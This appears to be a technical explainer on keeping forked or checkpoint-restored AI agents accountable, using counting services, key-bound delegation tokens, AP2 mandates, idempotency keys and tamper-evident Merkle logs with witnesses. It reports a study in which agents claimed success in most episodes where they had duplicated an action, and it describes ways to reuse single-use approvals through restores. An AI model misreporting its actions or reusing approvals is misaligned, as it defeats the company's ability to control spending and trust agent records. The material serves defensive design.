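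### A service that keeps count

Since neither copy can prove that it is alone, someone outside has to keep count. Eleven of the 72 applications relied on a trusted third party to prevent forking, and nine of those used a decentralised ledger. For the purchasing agent, a company could run such a service itself:

1. An instance starts with a new key and asks the service for the right to act as the purchasing agent.
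2. The service checks whether another instance is active under that name. If there is none, it records the new key and signs a permit valid for ten minutes.
3. A second instance asks for the same name. The service refuses, or gives it a name of its own if the company wants two buyers.
4. The bank accepts a payment order only with a valid permit and a signature from the key in it.

Crashes are the difficult case. If the first instance stops responding, the service cannot determine whether it has crashed or only lost its connection. The service can wait ten minutes for the permit to expire, but the company has no buyer in the meantime. If the service issues a new permit early, two instances may be able to pay at once. Shorter permits reduce the wait but make the agent depend more on the service being available.

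Briongos and colleagues object that trusted third parties are hard to find in practice. This matters less to a company that only wants to count its own agents than to strangers who have to agree on who does the counting. Two systems, ROTE and Narrator, spread the counting over a group of enclaves on different machines. But as *No Forking Way* points out for ROTE, an attacker can clone the whole group during set-up. Each group then keeps its own count and admits one copy. Preventing this still takes a trusted party at that stage, such as an administrator or a blockchain.

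Software can block or detect clones on a single machine without a counting service. One application, Proof of Luck, reserves every monotonic counter on the machine when it starts. This prevents clones from starting, but it also prevents other applications on the machine from using a counter. CloneBuster, a tool from the team behind the 72-application study, detects clones by timing. Enclaves running the same program use the same part of the processor's cache (its small, fast memory), so a clone keeps pushing the other's data out, and the resulting delays reveal it. In the researchers' tests, CloneBuster reached an F1 score of up to 0.99 with a demanding program running alongside. An F1 score combines missed clones and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect. The method can't detect a clone on another machine. That is acceptable for SGX because the saved secrets can't leave the machine,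 but an ordinary agent's memory can be copied to another one.

### Tokens that work only with one key

Many services let programs in with an access token, a string that stands for a permission. OAuth 2.0, the most common framework for such tokens, lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them, including a thief who finds one in a log file.

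A key-bound token contains the holder's public key or a hash of it. The service accepts the token only if the sender proves that it holds the matching private key. FAPI, the OpenID Foundation's security rules for high-risk interfaces such as those for bank transfers, requires key-bound tokens.

Binding a token to a key protects the token against a fork only as well as some other mechanism keeps the key from being copied. If the purchasing agent holds both in memory, the copy has both. If the key is in a chip or in a kernel outside the copied state, a copy on another machine has the token but cannot use it.

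### Three subagents with spending limits

Key-bound tokens also let an agent delegate, which means giving another agent a limited part of its own authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposed building delegation for AI agents on OAuth 2.0 and its login extension, OpenID Connect. Services often log an agent's actions as though the user had performed them. South recommends tokens that name both the person who gave the authority and the agent that uses it, which would fix this. South also expects the token to identify the specific instance, but it can do so only if each instance has its own name, because copies that share a name produce the same log entry.

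Suppose the company stops forking its purchasing agent, 7c1e, and lets it start three subagents instead. Each has its own key pair, held outside its memory. The company and its agent issue these tokens:

| Token | Holder | Spending limit | Valid until | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Purchasing agent | $900 | Friday | The company |
| T1 | Fasteners subagent | $400 | Thursday | Purchasing agent |
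| T2 | Packaging subagent | $300 | Thursday | Purchasing agent |
| T3 | Freight subagent | $200 | Thursday | Purchasing agent |

Each token contains its holder's public key, and each of the last three also refers to T0. The packaging subagent now orders boxes for $250 and sends the supplier the signed order with T2 and T0. The supplier checks the chain from the bottom up:

1. The signature on the order matches the public key in T2, so the order came from a holder of the packaging subagent's key.
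2. The signature on T2 matches the public key in T0, so the purchasing agent issued T2.
3. The signature on T0 matches the company's public key.
4. The limits never widen on the way down. The order is for $250, T2 allows $300 and T0 allows $900. T2 expires before T0 does.
5. The company has revoked neither token.

If the packaging subagent changed its own limit to $3,000, step 2 would fail because the signature would no longer match. If the purchasing agent issued the subagent a token for $3,000, step 4 would fail. For step 3, the supplier has to know from outside the chain, perhaps from a contract, that this key can commit the company's money. Eberhardt and Habiba observe that a signature attributes a record to an account's key but does not establish that the account holder may bind an organisation.

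The checks also don't limit total spending. The three limits add up to $900 only because the purchasing agent divided the money correctly. If it had issued three tokens for $900 each, all three would have passed step 4, and the subagents could have spent $2,700. A copy of the purchasing agent that could use its key could issue three more tokens with equally valid chains. Even a single $300 token allows two $250 orders from different suppliers unless a registry of entitlements adds them up.

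South describes two ways of producing the narrower tokens. With OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, the parent agent asks a central authorisation server to issue a reduced token for the subagent. This adds some delay, but the server can apply the company's policy each time and makes revocation easier. With Macaroons and Biscuits, two newer token formats, the holder of a token can make a more restricted version without contacting anyone. This is faster and suits agents that share no server. For spending money, the slower method seems preferable, because a server that issues every token can at least detect when three limits together exceed the parent's.

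### Revoking the parent's token

On Wednesday the company notices strange orders and revokes T0. Every supplier that carries out step 5 now rejects all four agents, because each chain ends in T0. If the company had revoked only T3, the freight subagent would have stopped and the others would have continued. Neither revocation would recover money the agents had already spent.

A supplier that checks only signatures and dates will keep accepting the subagents' orders until Thursday and the purchasing agent's until Friday. This problem is worst with tokens that agents narrow offline, because the company may not know which tokens exist. South calls revocation a "largely unsolved" problem for these systems, and notes that a user who cuts off the first agent has no clear, immediate way to cut off the agents further down the chain.

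Several mechanisms reduce the delay. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets an identity provider (the service that manages a company's logins) notify other services of a security event almost immediately. OpenID Provider Commands lets the provider instruct a service to end a particular account's session. Both require the receiving service to take part. If it doesn't, credentials that expire quickly and can be used only a limited number of times limit the damage.

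Revoking a token may also leave the agent registered and able to obtain new tokens. South therefore distinguishes revocation from de-provisioning, in which the company removes the identity and its permissions from every connected system. After a fork, either measure can target a single copy only if that copy has its own identifier. If two copies share a credential, the company cannot revoke it for the faulty one without stopping the other.

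### Payment mandates in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies similar ideas to shopping. Its central object is the mandate, a signed permission for a purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. Each type has an open form, which contains the user's conditions, and a closed form for one purchase.

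If the user is present, they approve the closed mandates directly. If not, the purchase takes more steps:

1. The user reads the conditions on a trusted screen, which must not be under the control of a language model, and approves the open mandates. These contain the agent's public key.
2. The agent finds suitable goods, and the merchant signs a description of the final purchase.
3. The agent signs the closed mandates with its private key. Hashes link them to the merchant's description and to the open mandates.
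4. The merchant, the payment processor and the credential provider (the firm that supplies the means of payment) check the closed mandates against the user's conditions.
5. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

Because of the public key in step 1, someone who steals only the open mandate can't use it. AP2 also recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish. A sample mandate in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, for a pair of trainers, is valid for one hour.

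AP2's rule against double spending can fail when an agent is forked. The rule relies on the shopping agent itself not to present another open mandate until it has received a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. Two copies with the same key and the same open mandate can each buy once without breaking the rule, because neither knows about the other's purchase. The merchant signs a separate description for each order, so the closed mandates refer to different purchases and don't look like repeats. If the only condition is a maximum of $600 per payment, both copies can spend $600.

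The protocol has a better defence for mandates that an agent may use repeatedly. The user can set a total budget, and whoever checks payments against it has to add up the earlier ones under the same mandate. With a budget of $900, the second payment of $600 would fail, whichever copy sent it, as long as one party sees both. This defence again relies on a service that keeps count, and it works even if nobody knows how many copies exist.

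AP2 does not yet cover the three subagents. Its specification notes that one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another, but leaves this out of scope. The company could approve a separate open mandate for each subagent's key, or have the parent agent make all the purchases.

### Adopted standards and drafts

The building blocks are much further along than the rules for applying them to agents:

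| Scheme | Use for agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange | Narrower tokens from a central server | Published standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) |
| SPIFFE | Short-lived identities for programs | Adopted industry standard |
| FAPI | Tokens bound to a key | Established OpenID Foundation specification |
| AP2 | Signed mandates for purchases | Published specification, still under development |
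| OAuth extension for agents acting for users | Tokens that name both user and agent | Proposal in October 2025 |
| SCIM schema for agents | Adding and removing agents like staff accounts | Experimental draft in October 2025 |
| Web Bot Auth | Signed web requests from agent platforms | IETF proposal in October 2025 |
| *Agent Authenticator*, *AgentKernel*, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | Keys and identities for agents | Research designs |

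Beyer's 2026 architecture for tracing agents back to a responsible human is an individual IETF draft. Anyone can submit one, so this status does not imply the IETF's endorsement. Web Bot Auth has more commercial backing, including from the web-security company Cloudflare, but it identifies the platform that runs an agent, so two copies on one platform could look the same to a website.

Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, where two working groups are continuing to standardise it. Lumar's *AP2*, a vendor's guide, dates the donation to April 2026 and in July still described adoption as "early pilots".

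In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it asked for comments on a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*). It received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since published a summary but not a draft project description, and its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments on whether a demonstration is the right approach.

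There is no common format yet for delegation chains. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, reports that both the NIST project and industry guidance treat this as an obstacle to adoption by large firms. Until there is one, a supplier that receives T2 and T0 from the packaging subagent may have no software that can read them.

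## Agents restored from a saved state: repeated actions and reused permissions

A company can make the double payment even without running two copies at once. Suppose the software framework that runs the purchasing agent step by step saves a checkpoint at 10:00, before the agent has paid the supplier. The agent pays at 10:01 and crashes at 10:02, and the framework restores the checkpoint. The agent's memory again shows an unpaid debt, so the agent pays a second time.

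Restoring an agent from a checkpoint forks its history. One branch runs from 10:00 to the crash, and the other starts again from 10:00. The payment made in the first branch still stands, because restoring the agent does not reverse the bank's records. Secure hardware researchers have long studied rollback and forking together, for example in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues, 2017).

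Tying a credential to one running copy doesn't help much when an agent is restored from a saved state. A limit of one live instance wouldn't exclude the restored agent, because the earlier instance is gone. If the restored agent got a new key, the bank could see that two instances had paid, but both signatures would still be valid.

### Why the second request looks new

When a program sends a payment order and gets no answer, it cannot determine whether the order or the reply was lost. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a reference that the program attaches to the order. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the original result instead of paying again.

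This works only if the retry has the same key. An ordinary program can resend the stored request, but a restored agent has lost that request, and its language model writes a new one. According to *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the text can differ even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run. If the agent has to make up the payment reference, the new one will differ from the first, and the bank will process a new payment.

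Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running on the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that rejected repeated references. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. The sample is small enough that a true rate of 80% would still produce ten out of ten about one time in ten. But the difference between the two groups is large enough to attribute the duplicates to the restore rather than to the model's general unreliability. A dishonest payee who runs a service that the agent relies on could also cause the crash deliberately after receiving the money.

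The same paper surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found at least 45 reports of repeated or stale tool actions, with at least one for each framework. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. The reports cover several kinds of fault, including retried web messages and agents running in parallel, so they don't measure how often restoring an agent causes trouble.

An agent can check whether a payment went through before it pays, but the check may miss a request that is still on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 simulated episodes that included failed requests and lost replies but no restores. When told to act exactly once, the strongest models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of episodes if a lookup could show whether it had already happened. If the first request was still on its way, they duplicated the action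 in 56% of episodes, because the lookup found nothing and the agent tried again.

Li also proves that checking alone cannot solve the second case unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. A lost request and a late one look the same until the late one arrives, so an agent that always finishes the job after a loss must sometimes resend a request that is only late.

Idempotency keys worked much better. When every service accepted them, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of episodes, and in all the remaining cases the agent had left out the key at first or changed it on the retry. Agents also reported success in 90% of the episodes with duplicates. Unlike Li's agents, a restored agent doesn't remember its first attempt, so it has less reason to check whether it has already acted and no old key to reuse.

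The key should therefore come from outside the model. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, built a system that gives each action an identifier, writes it to a ledger before sending the request, and computes the key from the identifier and the content. In 200 cases of a crash or a repeated request, the system produced no repeated effects, compared with 117 for each of three simpler set-ups. Xu then switched off the step that checks the target system to find out what happened before the crash. There were still no repeated effects, but the outcome stayed unresolved in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the action. The full system handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest set-up.

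For this preprint, Xu recorded the model's responses in advance and replayed them unchanged, so the tests don't cover an agent that rewrites its request after a restore. A rewritten request could get a different key.

### Approvals that work twice

A restore can also bring back a permission the agent has already used. In another experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a manager gives an agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, an employee restores the agent to the moment before it used the approval and directs it to a different customer.

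When the server checked only the signature, it accepted the old approval in both trials. When it also kept a record of used approvals, it rejected every attempt, though the paper does not report how many there were. The acceptances follow from the design, because the signature is just as valid the second time as the first, so they are credible even though two trials would normally be very weak evidence.

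The server can prevent reuse by giving each approval a unique number and marking the number as used when it accepts the approval. This works regardless of what the agent has in memory. If the approval also named the customer, the server could reject an attempt to use it for another customer without checking a list of used numbers. It would still need the list to stop a second use for the same purpose, such as paying one invoice twice.

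The list of used approvals must not revert to an earlier version either. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program companies use to store passwords and keys. When an administrator restored the database from a snapshot, a single-use token reappeared and could not be revoked.

The server also has to check the list and mark the approval as used in a single operation. In *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026), sixteen processes delivered the same human approval to a paused LangGraph workflow at the same time. The approved action ran sixteen times, in all ten repetitions and on both databases tested. Every process found the approval unused, because LangGraph did not reliably record its use until the approved step had finished. If that step waits ten seconds for a bank, any repeat of the approval that arrives during the wait can trigger the action again. Khan's repair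 makes each process claim the approval in the shared database before the step starts. The database allows only one claim, and with this repair the action ran once in every repetition.

### Restored states that never existed

Repeated payments and reused approvals are examples of failures in what Wu and colleagues call execution continuity. Under this property, the results, decisions and approvals that an agent carries across a restore must be consistent with some history that could have happened without the restore. A framework can violate this even if it restores a checkpoint exactly as its manual describes.

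In one demonstration, Hermes, a general-purpose agent, removes malware from a software project and then runs a security scan, which the project passes. A restore brings back the infected files but leaves the scan result in the agent's memory. The agent then releases the infected version as safe, relying on a scan of the cleaned files.

Wu and colleagues distinguish five kinds of failure. To measure them, they ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 executions, and restored one randomly chosen checkpoint in each execution.

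| Failure | What it could mean for the purchasing agent | Share of executions |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out part of the agent's state | The agent remembers approving a price list, but the file has since changed | 67.2% |
| The saved parts contradict each other | The notes say that an order form is correct, but the saved form still has the error | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | The supplier has closed the bank account in the agent's notes | 11.4% |
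| The second run takes a different course | The company approved one supplier, and the agent now picks another | 67.7% |
| The agent has no record of something it did outside | The bank has made the payment, but the agent's memory shows a debt | 2.3% |

The study counted a difference as relevant to security if it could change the outcome of the task. This is a broad test, so the high figures do not mean that two thirds of restores are dangerous. But the researchers built an attack on each of 30 confirmed failures, and every attack worked.

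The 2.3% figure is probably too low for a purchasing agent. Most of the benchmark tasks concerned local files, databases and simulated environments, so the agents rarely took outside actions that a restore could make them forget. Saving more of the machine helps only with the first two failures in the table. E2B, which saves the whole disk and memory, had neither, but about half of its executions took a different course after the restore.

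Changing when the agent saves did not reliably prevent the last failure in a test by Wu and colleagues. They took 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the record of it. When the agent acted first and recorded afterwards, recovery failed in 90 cases, typically because the agent repeated the action, for example by paying the supplier twice. When it recorded first and acted afterwards, recovery failed in 93, because the record showed an action that had never happened, such as a payment the supplier never received.

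### What frameworks do when they resume

Frameworks differ in what they repeat after a restore, and their documentation is not always a reliable guide. Khan wrote down six requirements for resuming a workflow:

- It continues from the last recorded state.
- No outside effect happens twice on the same branch.
- Each new branch follows the answer given to it.
- The framework refuses to save invalid data.
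- One approval counts once.
- The same saved records always lead to the same recovery decision.

Khan then tested five frameworks, mostly without a language model, so that chance differences in the model's output could not affect the results. A separate log outside the frameworks counted the real effects. No two frameworks behaved alike:

- LangGraph did not repeat finished work after a pause for human approval, but did repeat it after a crash.
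- CrewAI repeated finished work even though its documentation for the feature promises otherwise. Its own final total was correct, so the duplicate was visible only in the outside log.
- LlamaIndex Workflows repeats earlier steps in one common pattern and warns developers to make those steps safe to repeat.
- pydantic-graph refused to resume after a crash in the middle of a step. It duplicated nothing, but the work also stopped.
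- AutoGen AgentChat rejected saved data that Khan had tampered with, and restoring the same state twice caused no extra effects.

LangGraph also reused a person's approval of an action if they went back to the same checkpoint and refused it the second time. This happened in all 80 runs with two Claude models. LangGraph reuses the first recorded answer so that an accidental repeat gives the same result, but this also overrides a deliberate new answer.

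When a second "yes" arrives for an approval that someone has already used, the framework should do nothing if the network delivered the message twice, but it should run the step if the user wants to try it again on a new branch. Khan proves that no framework can get both cases right if the two messages look the same. Even a framework that chose at random would be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. The sender therefore has to mark a new branch explicitly.

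Khan also develops REMIT, a repair tool evaluated in the same paper, and so has a stake in the frameworks failing. The paper reports what happened on particular paths in particular versions and makes no claim about how common the failures are in practice.

### Rollback protection in secure hardware

Engineers faced a simpler form of this problem before language-model agents existed. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) considers protected programs that have to store their data on a disk that an attacker controls. For example, if a program limits the number of password guesses, an attacker can regain used guesses by restoring an old copy of its data.

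A hardware counter can show that a saved state is out of date, but a badly timed crash can prevent the program from starting again. If the power fails after the counter goes up and before the program saves its new state, no saved state will ever match the counter. Letting the program redo its last request would solve this, but an attacker could fake a crash and then send a different request.

Memoir avoids the dilemma by making the program deterministic, so that the same request from the same state always gives the same answer. Memoir keeps a short summary of all past requests in protected memory. After a crash, the program accepts a repeated request only if it fits that summary. An attacker who repeats a password guess gets the old answer and learns nothing new.

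*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) later spread the protection over several machines. If we leave aside cloning during set-up, an attacker can defeat *ROTE* only by resetting all the machines to their initial state.

These designs can protect an agent's saved data, but they don't prevent the repeated payment. Memoir can make a program that uses random choices deterministic by fixing the starting value of its random-number generator, but that would not remove the rounding differences in a language model. The system around the agent would have to save what the model wrote and reuse it. The designs are also stricter than most agent operators want. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes Memoir, ROTE and two similar systems as allowing a program's state to move only forwards. An operator may restore an agent on purpose, to correct a mistake or try another approach.

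### Return the old result or start a new branch

The rule that fits both uses is known as replay-or-fork. After a restore, an action that the agent has already performed returns its recorded result, and a different action requires a new branch with its own identifier. Zheng and colleagues propose to enforce this with a program that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every action that can't be undone. With the addition of Xu's check for unfinished actions, the purchasing agent's second attempt would go as follows:

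1. The restored agent asks to pay the supplier $600 under a new reference. The program finds the earlier payment in its log and returns the old receipt, and the bank receives nothing.
2. If the agent asks to pay a different supplier, the program blocks the request and shows the agent the earlier entry. The agent can go ahead only on a new branch, whose record names the branch it came from.
3. If the agent tries to use an approval again, the program warns it before the request goes out.
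4. If the log shows that a payment started but not how it ended, the program asks the bank. If the bank can't tell either, the payment waits for a person.

The difficulty is deciding whether two requests are the same. Zheng and colleagues propose having a second language model compare them, ignoring details such as reference numbers and times but not the amount or the recipient. If the company owes the same supplier $600 for each of two deliveries, the model might mistake the second payment for a repeat. The agent would then get the receipt for the first payment, and the second bill would stay unpaid. Comparing invoice numbers exactly seems safer wherever invoices have them. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison model could make mistakes or be deceived. They tested only the attacks and have not built the defence.

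Other software shows that the rule can work. Khan ran the same kind of workflow on DBOS, which records the result of each completed step and has a separate command for starting a new branch from a chosen step. When Khan killed the program during a pause for approval, DBOS resumed without repeating the finished step, and a new branch followed its own answer to the approval request. DBOS also passed all of Khan's other tests, but it took about three to five times as long as LangGraph to respond to an approval. The workflow's steps were fixed, so the tests didn't show what happens when a language model chooses different steps after a crash.

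A new branch should not give the agent a new right to spend. Khan's requirements count effects separately on each branch, so two branches may both perform the same action. That is reasonable for drafting a report but not for paying an invoice. For such cases Khan recommends an additional idempotency key at the service, so that the bank pays the invoice only once even if both branches request payment. Spending against a budget likewise needs to be counted across all branches.

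The log has to be kept where a restore can't reset it. If an operator could restore last week's log along with last week's agent, the record of the payment would disappear from both, and the program would let the agent pay again. Deleting the latest entries from the log would have the same effect, so anyone who relies on it also needs a way to detect missing entries.

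## How an append-only ledger exposes tampering

The log that keeps a restored agent from paying twice is useful only if others can tell when someone has changed an entry or deleted the latest ones. A ledger is append-only if people can add entries but not change or delete them. Software alone can't guarantee this, because whoever controls the disk can overwrite it. But software can make the ledger tamper-evident, which means that anyone who checks it can detect a later change.

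### A chain of hashes

The simplest tamper-evident record is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

```
hash of entry n = H( content of entry n ‖ hash of entry n−1 )
```

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, the purchasing agent's log could look like this:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
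| 1 | Company sets a budget of $900 | none | 5e21 |
| 2 | Agent orders parts for $600 | 5e21 | b80c |
| 3 | Parts arrive | b80c | 19f7 |
| 4 | Agent pays the supplier $600 | 19f7 | c4d3 |

Suppose someone changes the order in entry 2 to $500. The hash of entry 2 changes, so it no longer matches the b80c stored in entry 3. If the forger updates the hash stored in entry 3, the hash of entry 3 changes too and no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. To make the ledger consistent again, the forger has to recompute every later entry and ends up with a final hash other than c4d3.

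Anyone who wrote down c4d3 beforehand can therefore detect the change. Someone seeing the ledger for the first time has nothing to compare it with, and a fully recomputed chain is as consistent as the original.

Deleting the end of the ledger is even easier. If someone removes entry 4, the first three entries still form a valid chain, and the ledger has no record of the payment. *arcaeon-ledger*, a small logging tool for agents, lists this first among the things a hash chain does not prove.

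Having someone else keep a recent hash remedies both problems. But with a plain chain, confirming that an early entry belongs under the final hash of a long ledger is slow, because the checker has to recompute every link in between.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. It hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, defined a version that several agent designs have adopted. For the four entries above it gives:

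```
L1 = H( 0 ‖ entry 1 )      L2 = H( 0 ‖ entry 2 )
L3 = H( 0 ‖ entry 3 )      L4 = H( 0 ‖ entry 4 )

N12 = H( 1 ‖ L1 ‖ L2 )     N34 = H( 1 ‖ L3 ‖ L4 )

root = H( 1 ‖ N12 ‖ N34 )
```

The 0 and 1 at the front distinguish the hashes of entries from the hashes of pairs. Without them, a forger could join L1 and L2 and present the result as a ledger entry.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. Suppose the supplier has the root and a copy of entry 4 and wants to confirm that the ledger contains the payment. The log sends two hashes, L3 and N12, and the supplier does the rest:

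1. Compute L4 from entry 4.
2. Combine L3 and L4 to get N34.
3. Combine N12 and N34, and compare the result with the root.

If the payment in the tree were different or missing, the log could not produce hashes that lead to the root. The supplier also learns nothing about the content of the other three entries, as long as that content is hard to guess.

The proof for four entries needs two hashes because the tree has two levels above the entries. Each doubling of the ledger adds one level and one hash, so the proof for a ledger with 1,048,576 entries (2 to the power of 20) needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, that proof is 640 bytes.

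A consistency proof shows that an older tree is the beginning of a newer one. Suppose an auditor recorded the root, H( 1 ‖ N12 ‖ L3 ), when the ledger had three entries. The ledger now has four, and the log sends N12, L3 and L4. The auditor hashes N12 with L3 and gets the old root, which confirms that these hashes belong to the older ledger. The auditor then hashes L3 with L4, hashes N12 with the result, and gets the new root. Both roots were computed from N12 and L3, so the first three entries are unchanged. For the ledger with 1,048,576 entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

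If the log replaced the payment in fourth place with another entry, no consistency proof could connect the root that covered the payment to the new root.

### Signed tree heads and witnesses

The operator of a log commits to its contents by signing a statement, called a tree head, that gives the number of entries, the root and usually the time. If the operator later removes the payment, everyone who kept the earlier tree head has signed evidence against them.

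The operator can still show different versions of the ledger to different people, which is called equivocation. The supplier might see a ledger in which the agent paid, and the auditor one in which it did not. Each would receive proofs that are valid for their own version. They would discover the deception only by comparing the ledger heads they were given. Two heads with the same number of entries but different roots can't describe the same ledger.

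A witness is an independent party that makes this comparison and countersigns the head. *The Agent Record* (2026), a proposal for logs of AI agents, describes the work as follows:

1. The witness fetches the latest head.
2. It checks the operator's signature, using a key that did not arrive in the same response.
3. It checks a consistency proof from the last head it saw itself.
4. It countersigns the new head.
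5. It publishes the countersignature in a place where the operator cannot write.

If the new head covers fewer entries than the last one, or the consistency proof fails, the witness publishes a refusal. Anyone checking the record must treat the refusal as evidence against the new head.

A new witness has no earlier head to compare with, so its first countersignature shows only that the operator signed. *The Agent Record* does not count this first countersignature as confirmation, partly because anyone who can delete the witness's stored data can return it to this state. Restoring a witness from an old checkpoint would be worse, because the witness would accept any ledger that extended the old head, including one that contradicted heads it had signed since.

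Witnesses also protect only entries that a countersigned head already covers. The operator can still delete or rewrite anything newer. *The Agent Record*'s deployment produces a head every five minutes, but according to the *arcaeon-ledger* documentation, the longest gap between checks matters more than the average. A witness that normally checks every five minutes but was offline all Sunday leaves a day-long gap.

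### When the agent forks

Suppose the log is part of the agent's own files, and the operator forks the agent after entry 3. Each copy has the same three entries and adds its own fourth:

```
                              ┌── 4  first copy pays $600     head c4d3
1 ── 2 ── 3 (parts arrive) ───┤
                              └── 4  second copy pays $600    head 8b16
```

Both versions verify from beginning to end. If the copies share a key, both fourth entries also have valid signatures, and both trees have a valid consistency proof from the three-entry root. Nobody changed or deleted an entry, so there is no alteration for the hashes to reveal. An auditor who compares the two heads sees the same pattern that equivocation produces, even if nobody meant to deceive.

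#### One writer at a time

Dembowski (2026), in *Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents*, recommends locking the log file so that two processes can't write to it at once. This works if both copies of an agent use the same file, but a copy on another machine has its own file. After a restart, the protocol also checks that an agent's key matches the chain before the agent continues it. Both copies would pass this check, because the protocol lets agents keep their keys across restarts.

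The lock therefore has to be outside anything the fork copies. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) proposes one trusted program per machine, the kernel, that puts the actions of all agents in a single order. If both copies reported to the same kernel, their payments would appear as entries 4 and 5. But no agent on the machine can record anything while the kernel is down.

#### A declared branch

The company could also accept two histories and record where they separate. Before the second copy starts, the system records in the original log that copy 03d8 branches off after entry 3. The copy then gets its own log, whose first entry contains the hash of entry 3. An auditor can follow both histories and knows that neither replaces the other.

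A copy that nobody declares will continue the old chain. The agent drafts also lack a standard entry for declaring a copy. *The Agent Record* has entries for adding, replacing and revoking a key but none for a fork. Dembowski's protocol lets an entry refer to one in another agent's chain. This feature is meant for work that one agent hands to another, but it could also link a copy to its parent.

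#### Witnesses that refuse a second head

Witnesses can catch undeclared copies. If the first copy's head reaches a witness first, the witness countersigns it. The second copy's head also covers four entries but has a different root, so the witness refuses to countersign it. The accepted copy is the one whose head arrived first, which may not be the one the company wanted to continue.

If there are several witnesses, the two copies could get their heads countersigned by different witnesses. Requiring a majority to sign prevents this. If two of three witnesses must sign, two conflicting heads can both succeed only if at least one witness signs both. However, a witness's refusal to sign the second head comes after the payment unless the bank waits for the countersignatures before it pays.

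For an agent that spends money, a single writer seems best because it records both payments in one place before any audit. Declared branches suit work that copies can safely do in parallel. Witnesses are useful with either approach, in case there are copies the company doesn't know about.

### What Certificate Transparency caught and missed

Websites have relied on ledgers of this kind for more than a decade. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority (an organisation that issues certificates for websites), and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Under Certificate Transparency, a response to this attack, authorities submit their certificates to public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. Many browsers reject certificates without timestamps from at least two logs. The logs do not check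 whether a certificate is legitimate, so website owners have to search them for certificates they never requested.

The first version of the standard described comparing tree heads as an efficient way to catch a log that shows different things to different people. In the second version, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) concede that such a log can evade the auditing they describe, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. They leave the comparison between users, known as gossip, outside the standard, and witnesses are meant to provide the missing check.

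The logs have nevertheless exposed several untrustworthy authorities, which then lost their trusted status, according to *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) by Andrew Ayer, who runs the log-monitoring service Cert Spotter. The post also describes how one flipped bit ended a log called Yeti 2022. In June 2021, Cert Spotter computed the root of the log's first 65,569,149 entries and found that it did not match the signed head. The log's operator traced the mismatch to a flipped bit in one entry, probably caused by a hardware error or a cosmic ray. Ayer confirmed the single-bit error by flipping each bit of that entry's hash in turn until the result fitted the tree.

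The operator of Yeti 2022 could not repair the log. Changing the entry to match the wrong hash would have required breaking the hash function, and publishing a corrected root would have required signing two different heads for the same log size. The log stopped accepting entries, but websites were unaffected because each certificate has timestamps from several logs. A company that keeps its agents' records in a single ledger would have no other log to rely on.

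By Ayer's later count, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, logs failed 23 times between 2016 and 2025, and 16 of the failures were fatal. Four logs failed because they signed inconsistent heads. The causes are familiar from copied agents:

- In 2016, an operator used a log's key for a test log as well.
- In 2017, a log run by the company Venafi went wrong after an automatic restore from stored data. Sleevi (2017), in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, quotes the company's account, according to which the log lost no certificates but still published an inconsistent head.
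- In 2020, an operator connected a test log to the live data, which ruined two logs.

All of these came from a duplicated key, a restored state or a second writer, and none was an attempt to deceive. Ayer describes inconsistent heads as irrecoverable, so the log has to be retired. Among other measures, Ayer recommends a global lock like the one in the Sunlight log software, which detects reused keys and guards against multiple writers.

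In another six failures, logs issued timestamps for certificates that they never added. Ayer therefore advises log operators to sign and store the new head before returning a timestamp. *The Agent Record* recommends the riskier order, in which the agent gets a signed receipt as soon as the log accepts the entry. If the entry never appeared, the receipt would at least be evidence that the log had accepted it.

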